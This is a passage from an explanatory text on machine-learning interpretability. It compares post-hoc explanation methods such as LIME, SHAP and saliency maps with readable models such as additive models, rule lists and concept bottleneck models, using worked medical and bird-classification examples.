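where $z_1$ and $z_2$ stand for the shadow and the mark, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight that favours closer copies. If the weight halves with each feature removed, the best fit in percentage points is $-3.3 + 50z_1 + 40z_2$. LIME would report 50 points for the shadow and 40 for the mark. The formula gives about 87% for this patient, which is close to the model's 90%, but −3% for a copy with neither feature. If all four copies had the same weight, the coefficients would be 45 and 35, so the explanation depends on how the user defines "close".

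Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, over every order in which the features could be added. With two features there are two orders:

$$\phi_{\text{shadow}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(40-10)+(90-30)\big] = 45, \qquad \phi_{\text{mark}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(30-10)+(90-40)\big] = 35.$$

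The values add up to 80 percentage points, the full rise from 10% to 90%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this property efficiency and lists three others, one of which is that a feature with no effect gets a value of zero. SHAP, a widely used method, explains predictions with Shapley values. Programs usually have to estimate these values because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature.

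These values are correct, but the doctor could easily misread them. If she disregards the mark by subtracting its 35 points, she gets 55%, but the model's output without the mark is 40%. The figures differ because 30 of the 80 points appear only when both features are present, and the Shapley calculation splits those points equally between the two features.

Gradient saliency uses the network's parameters instead of altered copies. It computes

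$$E(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x},$$

the rate at which the output changes with each pixel, and displays the result as a heat map. For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every input, which is the whole model. For a neural network, it describes only tiny changes to one image. If the output has levelled off near 100%, the gradient at the shadow may be almost zero, even though erasing the shadow would change the diagnosis. Integrated gradients, a related method, addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

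A heat map also doesn't show what the network does with the highlighted pixels. Rudin shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), much of the literature assumes that an explanation should add information about the model beyond its prediction. Rudin's two maps add very little because they barely change with the label.

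### Explanations that depend on artificial inputs

Some of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP use may be unlike any real patient. Suppose that at the first hospital, every intensive-care patient had an X-ray from the portable scanner and nobody else did. Every patient in the training data then has both features or neither. The three models below all give 90% to patients with both and 10% to patients with neither.

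| Model | Output for intensive care without the mark | Output for the mark without intensive care | Shapley value of intensive care | Shapley value of the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 80 | 0 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 0 | 80 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 90 | −10 |

The models agree on every patient at the first hospital, but their explanations are completely different. The differences come from two kinds of patient that were absent from training, so the training data do not determine the models' outputs for them. In effect, the explanation method creates a diversity shift and measures how the model behaves under it.

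The Shapley values may be useful. If the second hospital uses its portable scanner on ordinary patients, model B will give many of them a false alarm, and the values show this in advance. But if no such patients ever appear, the values describe behaviour that affects no one. A doctor who reads that the mark lowered a patient's risk by 10 points under model C would learn nothing about real patients.

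Selbæk and Hammer (2026) examined how such dependence between features affects explanations in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They added up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature and measured how well the sum reproduced the model's predictions on unseen data. One method they tested was the partial dependence plot, which sets a feature to a chosen value in every case, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's outputs. They proved that the sum of these plots is the best possible additive summary of a model if the features are independent, and that this fails if they are dependent. In their experiments, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on independent features and better than the other methods on real data with dependent features.

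In tests, some common measures of explanation quality gave better scores to deliberately damaged explanations than to the originals, so a developer can't assume that a good score indicates a good explanation.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Heat maps are often convincing because they outline the object a person would look at. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the parameters of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the input. If a map explains the trained network, it should change a great deal when the learned parameters are replaced.

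Gradient maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients while working back through the network, hardly changed even when every layer was random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation.

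With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. This can happen even when the gradients are meaningless, because the method multiplies them by the image. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, soon bore no relation to the original ones.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures very similar to some saliency maps.

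A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that all the tested methods with unmodified gradients responded to random parameters, so the failure is specific to certain methods. Passing the check does not prove that a map is faithful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the check as a condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites later work by Yona and Greenfeld, according to which the results depend on the data, so researchers shouldn't compare methods by this check alone. Earlier work cited by Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated that attackers can also deliberately make saliency maps misleading.

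### Do imperfect explanations do harm?

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises the critics' view that post-hoc explanations are rationalisations that match the model's reasoning only by chance, if at all. That is too strong for gradient maps, which did respond to the network's parameters in sanity checks. But a doctor who sees only the heat map can't tell whether the method behind it passed those checks.

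A wrong explanation does more harm when nobody checks it. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, and writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. If a heat map highlights that word, a developer can erase it and run the network again. If the output stays the same, the wrong explanation has wasted only a few minutes. A judge who accepts an explanation as the reason for a risk score usually can't test it this way.

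Scientists can check explanations too. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) mentions a new structural class of antibiotics that researchers discovered with explainable deep learning, and a better understanding of strategy in board games. A laboratory can test whether a compound kills bacteria even if the explanation that suggested it was unfaithful. This use is compatible with Rudin's argument, which concerns high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, and she accepts black boxes for exploring data.

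### Are readable models accurate enough?

Rudin's claim about accuracy is mainly about tabular data with meaningful features. Her best-known example compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS and the list had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

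A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A short list also reduces clerical mistakes because there are fewer entries to fill in. If each entry on a form has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

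The comparison suggests that the extra factors in COMPAS add little accuracy. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, according to Rudin, it would probably be readable if its owner published it. She also cites a 2018 credit-scoring contest, run by the company FICO, that required entrants to build a black box and explain it. A readable additive model won a prize, and black boxes were no more accurate on the contest's data. These are only two applications, and the next section covers accuracy on many more datasets.

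Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate readable models. She argues that if the Rashomon set, the set of models almost as accurate as the best one, is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model. On this view, underspecification is an opportunity to find one. But a large set doesn't guarantee a readable member. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty ResNet-50s were about equally accurate, and none was readable. They all had the same design, though, so they don't rule out a readable model with a different design.

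*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a faithful post-hoc explanation can be arbitrary, because an equally accurate model from the Rashomon set might have given the doctor a different reason for the same diagnosis. Readable models share this problem, since slightly different training data could lead CORELS to different rules. Rudin acknowledges the instability but thinks it may help, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

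Readable models also take more work to build. Someone who knows the field has to decide what "readable" means there, and finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem. Rudin thinks the extra work is worthwhile when a flawed model could put someone in prison. She thinks making money from these models is a bigger obstacle, since a company can't easily charge for each prediction from three published rules.

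### Do people make better decisions with readable models?

Zachary Lipton argued in 2018 that interpretability is poorly defined. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), his point is that different people need different properties from an explanation, and no single post-hoc method provides them all. A doctor wants the reason for one diagnosis, a developer wants to find shortcuts the model has learned that affect many patients, and a patient may want to know what would change the result. Readable models don't meet all these needs either. A developer can look up any coefficient in a linear model with a thousand features, but a doctor can't work out the prediction in her head. Rudin agrees that interpretability has no single definition and must be defined for each field.

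Being able to predict a model's output may not help people decide when to trust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of features and whether their workings were visible. People who saw a model with few features and visible workings were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped them.

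This result weakens the claim that readable models lead to better decisions, but it doesn't support post-hoc explanations, which also have to be shown to improve decisions. Readability also has uses that the experiments didn't measure. For example, a developer who sees that a scoring system gives points for the scanner's mark can remove those points before any doctor uses the system.

### Networks that look interpretable

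Rudin's example for images is the prototype network. It compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities:

$$\text{score for a class} = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x),$$

where $s_k(x)$ is the similarity between the image and prototype $k$. A network might identify a sparrow because its head resembles the head of a sparrow in the training data. Rudin writes that these explanations are the network's actual computations.

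Baniecki and Biecek dispute that this makes the network interpretable. They took ProtoViT, a prototype network that Rudin helped develop, trained it to recognise 200 bird species, and replaced its prototypes with parts of car photographs. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% in one version of the network, from 86.1% to 83.6% in another, and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest. In one case, the network identified a bird mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4.

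The formula was still faithful, since the weighted similarities determined the answer. But the network calculates similarity from activations that nobody can read, and two images with similar activations may look quite different to a person. When the prototypes are birds, people see a resemblance and assume that the network relied on it. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias. They replaced the prototypes deliberately, so ordinary prototypes may still be meaningful, but high accuracy is no evidence that they are.

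Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, trained on images of skin lesions and bones. The planted patterns changed most predictions, and the network's explanations often failed to reveal them. PIP-Net is also supposed to abstain on unfamiliar inputs, but in their tests the medical networks classed about 65% of bird photographs as in-distribution and never abstained.

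These experiments covered only prototype networks, so they aren't evidence against scoring systems or rule lists, whose inputs already have a clear meaning. Baniecki and Biecek see more promise in concept bottleneck models, which predict named human concepts first, but note that nobody had yet tested whether backdoors could be hidden in them. Ji, Sun and colleagues make the broader point that even when a network is built to represent each feature's contribution, those contributions may still reflect spurious correlations unless its training prevents this.

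### Tests for built-in interpretability

A developer who claims that a model is interpretable should state which part of it people can read, and for what purpose. She can then test the claim:

1. Recalculate the output from the explanation alone. A scoring system passes because its points add up to the score. The network with car prototypes passes too, so this test is not enough.
2. Change one thing in the input. If she erases the shadow from an X-ray, the part of the explanation labelled "shadow" should change, and the other parts should stay roughly the same.
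3. Replace the meaningful parts with meaningless ones, as Baniecki and Biecek did. If accuracy hardly drops, it can't be used as evidence that people have understood those parts correctly.
4. Train the model again with a different random seed or slightly different data. If the same patient gets the same diagnosis for a different reason, the doctor should know that the reason is one of several the data would support.
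5. Give the model to the people who will use it, and compare their decisions with those of people who see only the predictions. The test cases should include some that the model gets wrong.
6. Report its accuracy next to that of the best black box on the same data, including data from hospitals absent from training. Rudin proposes a similar rule for companies that introduce black boxes, which would have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

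## Can readable models match black boxes on tabular data?

Tabular data have one row per case and one column per feature. In a hospital's table, the columns might be age, blood pressure and whether the patient has asthma. A doctor already knows what these columns mean, so she can read the whole model if it combines them simply enough. Additive models, small decision trees and rule lists are different ways of combining columns simply.

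### Additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and $f_i$ is a curve that gives the contribution of feature $i$ at each of its values. If the outcome is yes or no, the expected outcome $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the probability $p$ of a yes, and $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds can take any value, so the sum always corresponds to a valid probability.

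A linear model has to use a straight line for each feature, but a generalized additive model (GAM) can use a curve. Its curve for age could be flat until 50 and then rise steeply. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that contributions are easy to isolate in such a model because it only adds them. A doctor can look up a 70-year-old's age contribution on a graph, and it will be the same for every 70-year-old.

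That is also a weakness, because sometimes the effect of one feature depends on another. A fever might be more dangerous in old patients than in young ones. A GA2M therefore adds terms for a selected set $S$ of feature pairs:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in S} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each pair term depends on only two features, so a developer can draw it as a heat map, for example with age on one axis and temperature on the other.

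### How an explainable boosting machine fits the curves

Early GAMs used smooth curves called splines. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses what Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, describe as a cyclic gradient boosting procedure. For a numerical outcome, such as days spent in hospital, it works roughly as follows:

1. Set $b$ to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
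2. For each patient, subtract the prediction from the true outcome. The difference is the residual.
3. Fit a very small decision tree to the residuals using only the first feature, and add a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
4. Recalculate the residuals and do the same for the second feature, then the third, until every feature has had a turn.
5. Return to the first feature and repeat, often thousands of times, until the error on held-out patients stops falling.
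6. For a GA2M, keep these curves fixed, find the pairs of features that best explain the remaining residuals, and fit their terms in the same way.

Suppose patients over 65 stay for 10 days on average and younger patients for 6, with equal numbers of each. The constant is 8, and the residuals average +2 for the older patients and −2 for the younger ones. If the algorithm adds a tenth of each tree's prediction, the first visit to age raises the curve by 0.2 days for older patients and lowers it by 0.2 for younger ones. If no other feature explains the difference, the second visit moves the curve another 0.18 days in the same directions, and after 50 visits the average residual in each group is within about 0.01 days of zero.

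An EBM may contain thousands of trees, but all the trees for one feature add up to a single curve, so nobody has to read the trees themselves. Gradient-boosted trees such as LightGBM and XGBoost, which are among the most widely used black boxes for tabular data, also fit small trees to residuals, but a single tree can combine many features, so the trees do not reduce to a few graphs.

### The pneumonia model

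*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear formula for the log-odds.

Another model learned readable rules from the same data, including one that said asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept them alive. Using the model would have changed the relationship between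 asthma and death, which makes this an auto-induced concept shift.

The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they had no way to find other dangerous patterns that the rule learner had missed. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower accuracy.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a GA2M on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 features. Its AUROC was 0.86, above the 0.85 of both random forests (averages of many decision trees) and boosted trees. The GA2M also learned that asthma lowers risk, and it learned a similar effect for a history of chest pain. This time the researchers could see both effects in the model and change them.

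Consider an invented patient with asthma whose contributions are +0.8 for age, +0.5 for blood pressure and −0.6 for asthma, with a constant of −2.0:

$$-2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 - 0.6 = -1.3, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.3}} \approx 21\%.$$

If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the log-odds become −0.7 and the risk rises to 33%. The edit requires no retraining, and predictions for patients without asthma stay the same if their asthma term was already zero. The size of the change in risk depends on the patient's other features. For an asthmatic patient with a predicted risk of 2%, the same edit would raise it to 3.6%.

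Zero may not be the right value, though. If asthma without intensive care adds 0.4 to the log-odds, this patient's risk is 43%. The training data can't supply that number because few of the asthmatic patients in it went without intensive care, so the edit replaces a known error with a doctor's judgement.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, because the model might learn the same pattern from related columns, such as inhaler prescriptions, where a doctor would be less likely to notice it. Keeping the column lets the asthma term absorb much of the effect, so a doctor can find and remove it.

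The edit would also probably lower the model's accuracy on held-out data, because the asthmatic patients in that data had received intensive care too. A developer who chose between the two versions by held-out accuracy would then pick the one with the error.

The asthma error was easy to catch because any doctor would question the result, but an odd bend in the curve for a blood test might look plausible. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes an additive model built from rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias, measurement artefacts or sampling patterns. It advises against treating them as causal or diagnostic thresholds until experts in the field have validated them.

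### Sparse trees and rule lists

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests with a prediction at the end of each branch, called a leaf. A rule list is a chain of "if" statements, and the first one that applies determines the prediction. Both can represent interactions that a GAM can't, because the result of each test determines what the model checks next. They are readable only if they are small, or "sparse".

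Standard algorithms build decision trees greedily. They split the cases on the question that separates them best, then split each resulting group the same way, and never revise an earlier split. Suppose a treatment fails in patients who take exactly one of two drugs and works in those who take both or neither. If half of the patients take each drug, independently of the other, then neither drug alone predicts the outcome. A greedy algorithm may therefore never split on either drug, even though a tree with four leaves that splits on both would be right every time.

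An optimal algorithm instead minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, the same kind of objective used by CORELS, the program that found Rudin's three-rule list. It searches all the trees that can be built from the available questions. There are far too many to score one by one, so it has to rule out large groups of them at once. This is easier to follow for a rule list. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per rule, and the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of cases, for a score of 0.36. The algorithm then reaches a list whose first two rules already misclassify 35% of cases. Later rules can't correct these errors, because they apply only to cases that the first two rules did not catch. Every list that starts this way must score at least 0.37, so the algorithm can discard them all. Once it has ruled out every alternative, it has proved that its best list is optimal.

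The proof covers only the training data, the chosen penalty and the questions supplied. It does not show that the list will be accurate for new patients or that its rules make medical sense.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy trees with Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT), a method that finds provably optimal trees for yes-or-no features. On 79 classification datasets, the two had similar accuracy, with a slight advantage for the greedy trees. The optimal trees were much smaller but took about 100 times as long to train. These results support choosing GOSDT for more readable trees rather than for better predictions.

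### How accurate are readable models?

The three-rule list that Rudin compared with COMPAS, a commercial tool, had a similar error rate. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found much the same using data on 7,214 defendants from the same Florida county. COMPAS was right in 65.4% of cases, and a logistic regression that used only age and number of earlier convictions was right in 66.8%. A nonlinear black box that they trained on seven features was right in 65.2%. Unlike Rudin's comparison, this one includes a trained black box, but it covers only one prediction task.

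Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They tested seven kinds of GAM against five black boxes (random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two types of neural network), as well as linear models and single decision trees. They tuned every model on 20 datasets, half for classification and half for regression, which predicts a number, for a total of 68,500 runs. The GAMs were competitive with the black boxes, and Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This does not imply that a GAM will match the best black box on every dataset.

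*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a systematic review of 143 papers with 430 datasets, likewise found no consistent advantage for either type of model. However, gradient-boosted trees, which are also black boxes, generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*.

Larger benchmarks show a gap between readable models and the leaders. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their own spline-based GA2M on the 300 datasets in the TALENT benchmark. It ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in both binary and multiclass classification. They describe this as the top third, although 11th of 29 falls just outside it. They did not tune the model for each dataset, so it might do better with tuning. A later section covers the paper's comparison of the model with LightGBM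 under distribution shift.

Among readable models, EBMs are a good first choice. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, on 216 datasets. They did not test any black boxes. EBMs ranked first in regression, though their scores did not differ significantly from those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead, and most of the other methods were too close to rank. An earlier study found that a rival additive model could beat EBMs, but that study had switched off the EBMs' pair terms. Billa and colleagues attribute the result to this, which suggests that pair terms matter for accuracy.

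### Tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons predate today's strongest black boxes, tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of real or artificial tables. A developer gives the model her whole training table and a new patient's row, and it predicts the missing outcome without further training. TabPFN-3.5, which Prior Labs released in September 2026, has 220 million parameters. Its prediction for one patient can depend on every row in the table, so a doctor can't trace it as she would trace a sum of curves.

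*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard for tabular models. The researchers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, poor-quality data and tables that did not represent a real prediction task. They rank models by Elo, a rating system also used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win on about 91% of comparisons. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points.

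| Model | Elo on TabArena |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 |
| RealMLP, a neural network (tuned and combined) | 1474 |
| LightGBM (tuned and combined) | 1404 |
| LightGBM (default settings) | 1178 |

These figures come from the developer's own report, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). "Combined" means the final prediction blends several versions of the model with different settings. By the Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 should beat the tuned LightGBM in about 93% of comparisons. LightGBM gains 226 points from tuning and combining, so beating an untuned black box is weak evidence that a readable model can match a tuned one.

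Erickson and colleagues included an EBM among their original 16 models, but the leaderboards in the Prior Labs report do not list one, so they do not show how an EBM compares with TabPFN-3.5. If good GAMs perform about as well as boosted trees, as Kruschel and colleagues found, then good GAMs are probably well behind TabPFN-3.5 too. This inference combines results from different datasets, and somebody should test it directly.

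*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claims that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy, even on fixed benchmark datasets. The paper appeared before tabular foundation models became the top performers, so the claim needs new evidence.

Elo measures how often one model beats another, but not by how much. A model that is right for 90.1% of patients on every dataset would always beat one that is right for 90.0%. Relative measures can also exaggerate small differences. Reducing an error rate from 0.3% to 0.2% removes a third of the errors but helps only one patient in a thousand. Prior Labs found that two datasets with almost perfect scores accounted for most of TabPFN-3.5's deficit against a rival on one such measure.

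TabArena also uses random splits, so it does not test models on new hospitals or later years. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes datasets whose test cases come from groups absent from training or from a later period. Tuned neural networks still did best on those datasets and on very large ones, though TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors when Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows.

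*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, then trying a GAM, and choosing something more complex only if the gain is significant and relevant. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy may well be relevant for a hospital that sees 10,000 patients a year, since it amounts to 100 patients. But the developer should check that the gain persists at other hospitals, because the model that relied on the scanner's mark in the earlier example was also five points ahead at the first hospital.

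### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin's argument that accurate readable models often exist relies on the Rashomon set of almost equally accurate models. If $f^*$ is the model with the lowest average loss in a class $\mathcal{H}$, the set is

$$\{f \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{R}(f) \le \hat{R}(f^*) + \varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy that the developer will accept. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

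A rough calculation shows why the size of the set matters. Suppose one model in a thousand belongs to the set, and there are 5,000 simple models. If the simple models were a random sample of all models, the chance that at least one belongs to the set would be $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99%. If only one model in a million belonged, the chance would be about 0.5%. Simple models are not a random sample, so the calculation illustrates the argument but doesn't prove that a good simple model exists for any particular dataset.

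The set tends to be large when the outcome is hard to predict from the available data. Whether someone will be arrested within two years depends on many events that no table records. Once a model has used age and criminal history, there may be little left to learn, and the methods in Dressel and Farid's comparison all scored between 65% and 67%.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, found that different learning algorithms tended to perform similarly on datasets with large Rashomon sets. A developer can use this as a rough check. If a boosted tree, a neural network and a linear model score about the same, she has good reason to look for a simple model. If one complex model scores much higher than the rest, the underlying rule may be complicated and the data clean enough to reveal it. A simple model of equal accuracy is then less likely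 to exist, unless she can find better features.

### Limits of readable models

When two features almost always occur together, the data don't determine how to divide an effect between them. In the example of hospital stays, suppose the table also records whether a patient draws a pension, and that everyone over 65 draws one and nobody younger does. An EBM that takes steps of one tenth and visits age first would attribute about 1.05 of the 2 days to age and 0.95 to the pension. Another additive model could attribute all 2 days to either feature and make the same predictions. The roughly equal split comes from the fitting procedure and is not evidence that pensions lengthen hospital stays.

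Such models can disagree about patients who have only one of the two features, as in the earlier example of intensive care and the scanner's mark. The split also changes the effect of editing a model. Suppose the pneumonia model had divided its asthma effect equally between asthma and inhaler prescriptions, at −0.3 each. Setting the asthma term to zero would then raise the invented patient's risk only from 21% to 27%, because the other half of the error would remain.

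An additive model can also have too many terms to inspect. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 possible pairs. EBMs select a limited number of them, but the GA2M of Dimitriadis and colleagues includes every pair. Some of its learned surfaces also had sharp bends in regions without training data, so a doctor would partly be reading guesswork. A program can list the ten largest contributions for one patient, which helps with that patient's diagnosis, but a developer who wants to find every dangerous pattern before the model is deployed still has to check all the terms.

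Some effects involve more than two features. A drug might be dangerous only for patients who have kidney disease and also take a second drug. A GA2M can only approximate this with its pair terms. In the extreme case, there are three yes-or-no features, and the outcome depends on whether the number present is odd. If all combinations are equally common, no single feature or pair of features helps predict the outcome, so a GA2M does no better than chance. A tree with eight leaves would represent this rule exactly, but a similar rule for ten features would need 1,024.

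Raw images and text are harder still, because their basic units mean little on their own. A GAM for X-rays would have one curve for each pixel. The same shadow could fall on different pixels in two patients, so a doctor would learn nothing about pneumonia from a curve for one pixel's brightness. For her to read the model, the pixels must first be converted into features she recognises.

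## Can image classifiers decide through human concepts?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses a neural network to convert pixels into features that people recognise, and then decides from those features alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided the model into two parts:

$$\hat{c} = \phi(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \psi(\hat{c}).$$

For a chest X-ray, the network $\phi$ might estimate whether there is a shadow on the lung and whether there is fluid around it. A much simpler model $\psi$, often a weighted sum, then computes the probability of pneumonia from these estimates alone. If $\phi$ wrongly indicates a shadow, a doctor can correct the estimate, and $\psi$ will recalculate the probability.

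Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The knee concepts were ten features that radiologists use to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs, and the bird concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is black.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose the model receives a photograph of a yellow-billed cuckoo taken in poor light. For each concept, $\phi$ computes a logit, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. The numbers below are invented.

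| Concept | Logit | Probability | Weight for black-billed cuckoo | Weight for yellow-billed cuckoo | Logit after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black bill | 1 | 73% | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Yellow bill | −1 | 27% | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| White belly | 3 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

To score a species, $\psi$ multiplies each logit by its weight and adds the results. The black-billed cuckoo gets $1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5$ and the yellow-billed cuckoo gets $-1 - 1 + 1.5 = -0.5$, so the model wrongly picks the black-billed cuckoo. The belly counts equally for both species, so the error comes entirely from the bill.

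A birdwatcher who notices yellow on the bill can correct this without knowing the species. Koh and colleagues grouped related concepts, so a single answer about bill colour changes both bill concepts. Their program replaces a present concept's logit with the 95th percentile value from the training data, and an absent concept's logit with the 5th percentile value. If those values are 3 and −3, the scores become −4.5 and 7.5, and the model's answer changes to the yellow-billed cuckoo.

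### Three ways to train the model

Training can minimise two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ measures errors in the concepts, and the label loss $L_Y$ measures errors in the final answer. In independent training, $\phi$ learns to predict the concepts and $\psi$ learns to predict the label from the true concepts. In sequential training, the developer trains $\phi$ first, and $\psi$ then learns from its estimates. In joint training, both parts learn together:

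$$\min_{\phi,\,\psi} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(\psi(\phi(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(\phi_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

A small $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the final answer than on the concepts. The next table gives the original results. Knee error is the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Knee error |
|---|---|---|---|
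| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard network, no concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on the bird images but did not lower it on the knee images. The difference probably arises because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the knee grade.

The way the birds were labelled also makes the low attribute error less impressive. To remove noise, Koh and colleagues gave every bird the attributes that most members of its species had, so a crow counted as having black wings even if its wings were hidden. A network can do well on such labels by recognising the species first and then reporting its usual attributes, although it was meant to identify the species from the attributes.

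Corrections helped considerably. On the knee task, supplying the true values of two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, partly because the program chose the groups at random. Independent training benefited most on both tasks, since its $\psi$ had learned from true concepts and corrections supply true concepts. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with a very small $\lambda$, correcting its concepts made the final answer slightly worse.

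*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also found that corrections generally work best after independent training. On SkinCon, a set of skin images, corrections increased the average error of sequentially and jointly trained models, regardless of how the researchers chose the concepts to correct.

These corrections came from the datasets' labels. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because a real birdwatcher would sometimes be wrong about the bill. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) report that systematic tests with real users are still scarce.

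### Leakage

Joint training can cause leakage, in which concept scores carry information that the concept names do not describe. Suppose two species both have black bills, and $\phi$ assigns "black bill" a probability of 90% for one and 70% for the other. Both scores correctly indicate a black bill, but $\psi$ can use the difference to tell the species apart, even though it has nothing to do with their bills. Training barely penalizes the lower score. With the usual log loss and $\lambda = 0.01$, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, predicting 70% instead of 90% adds only about 0.0025 to the total loss.

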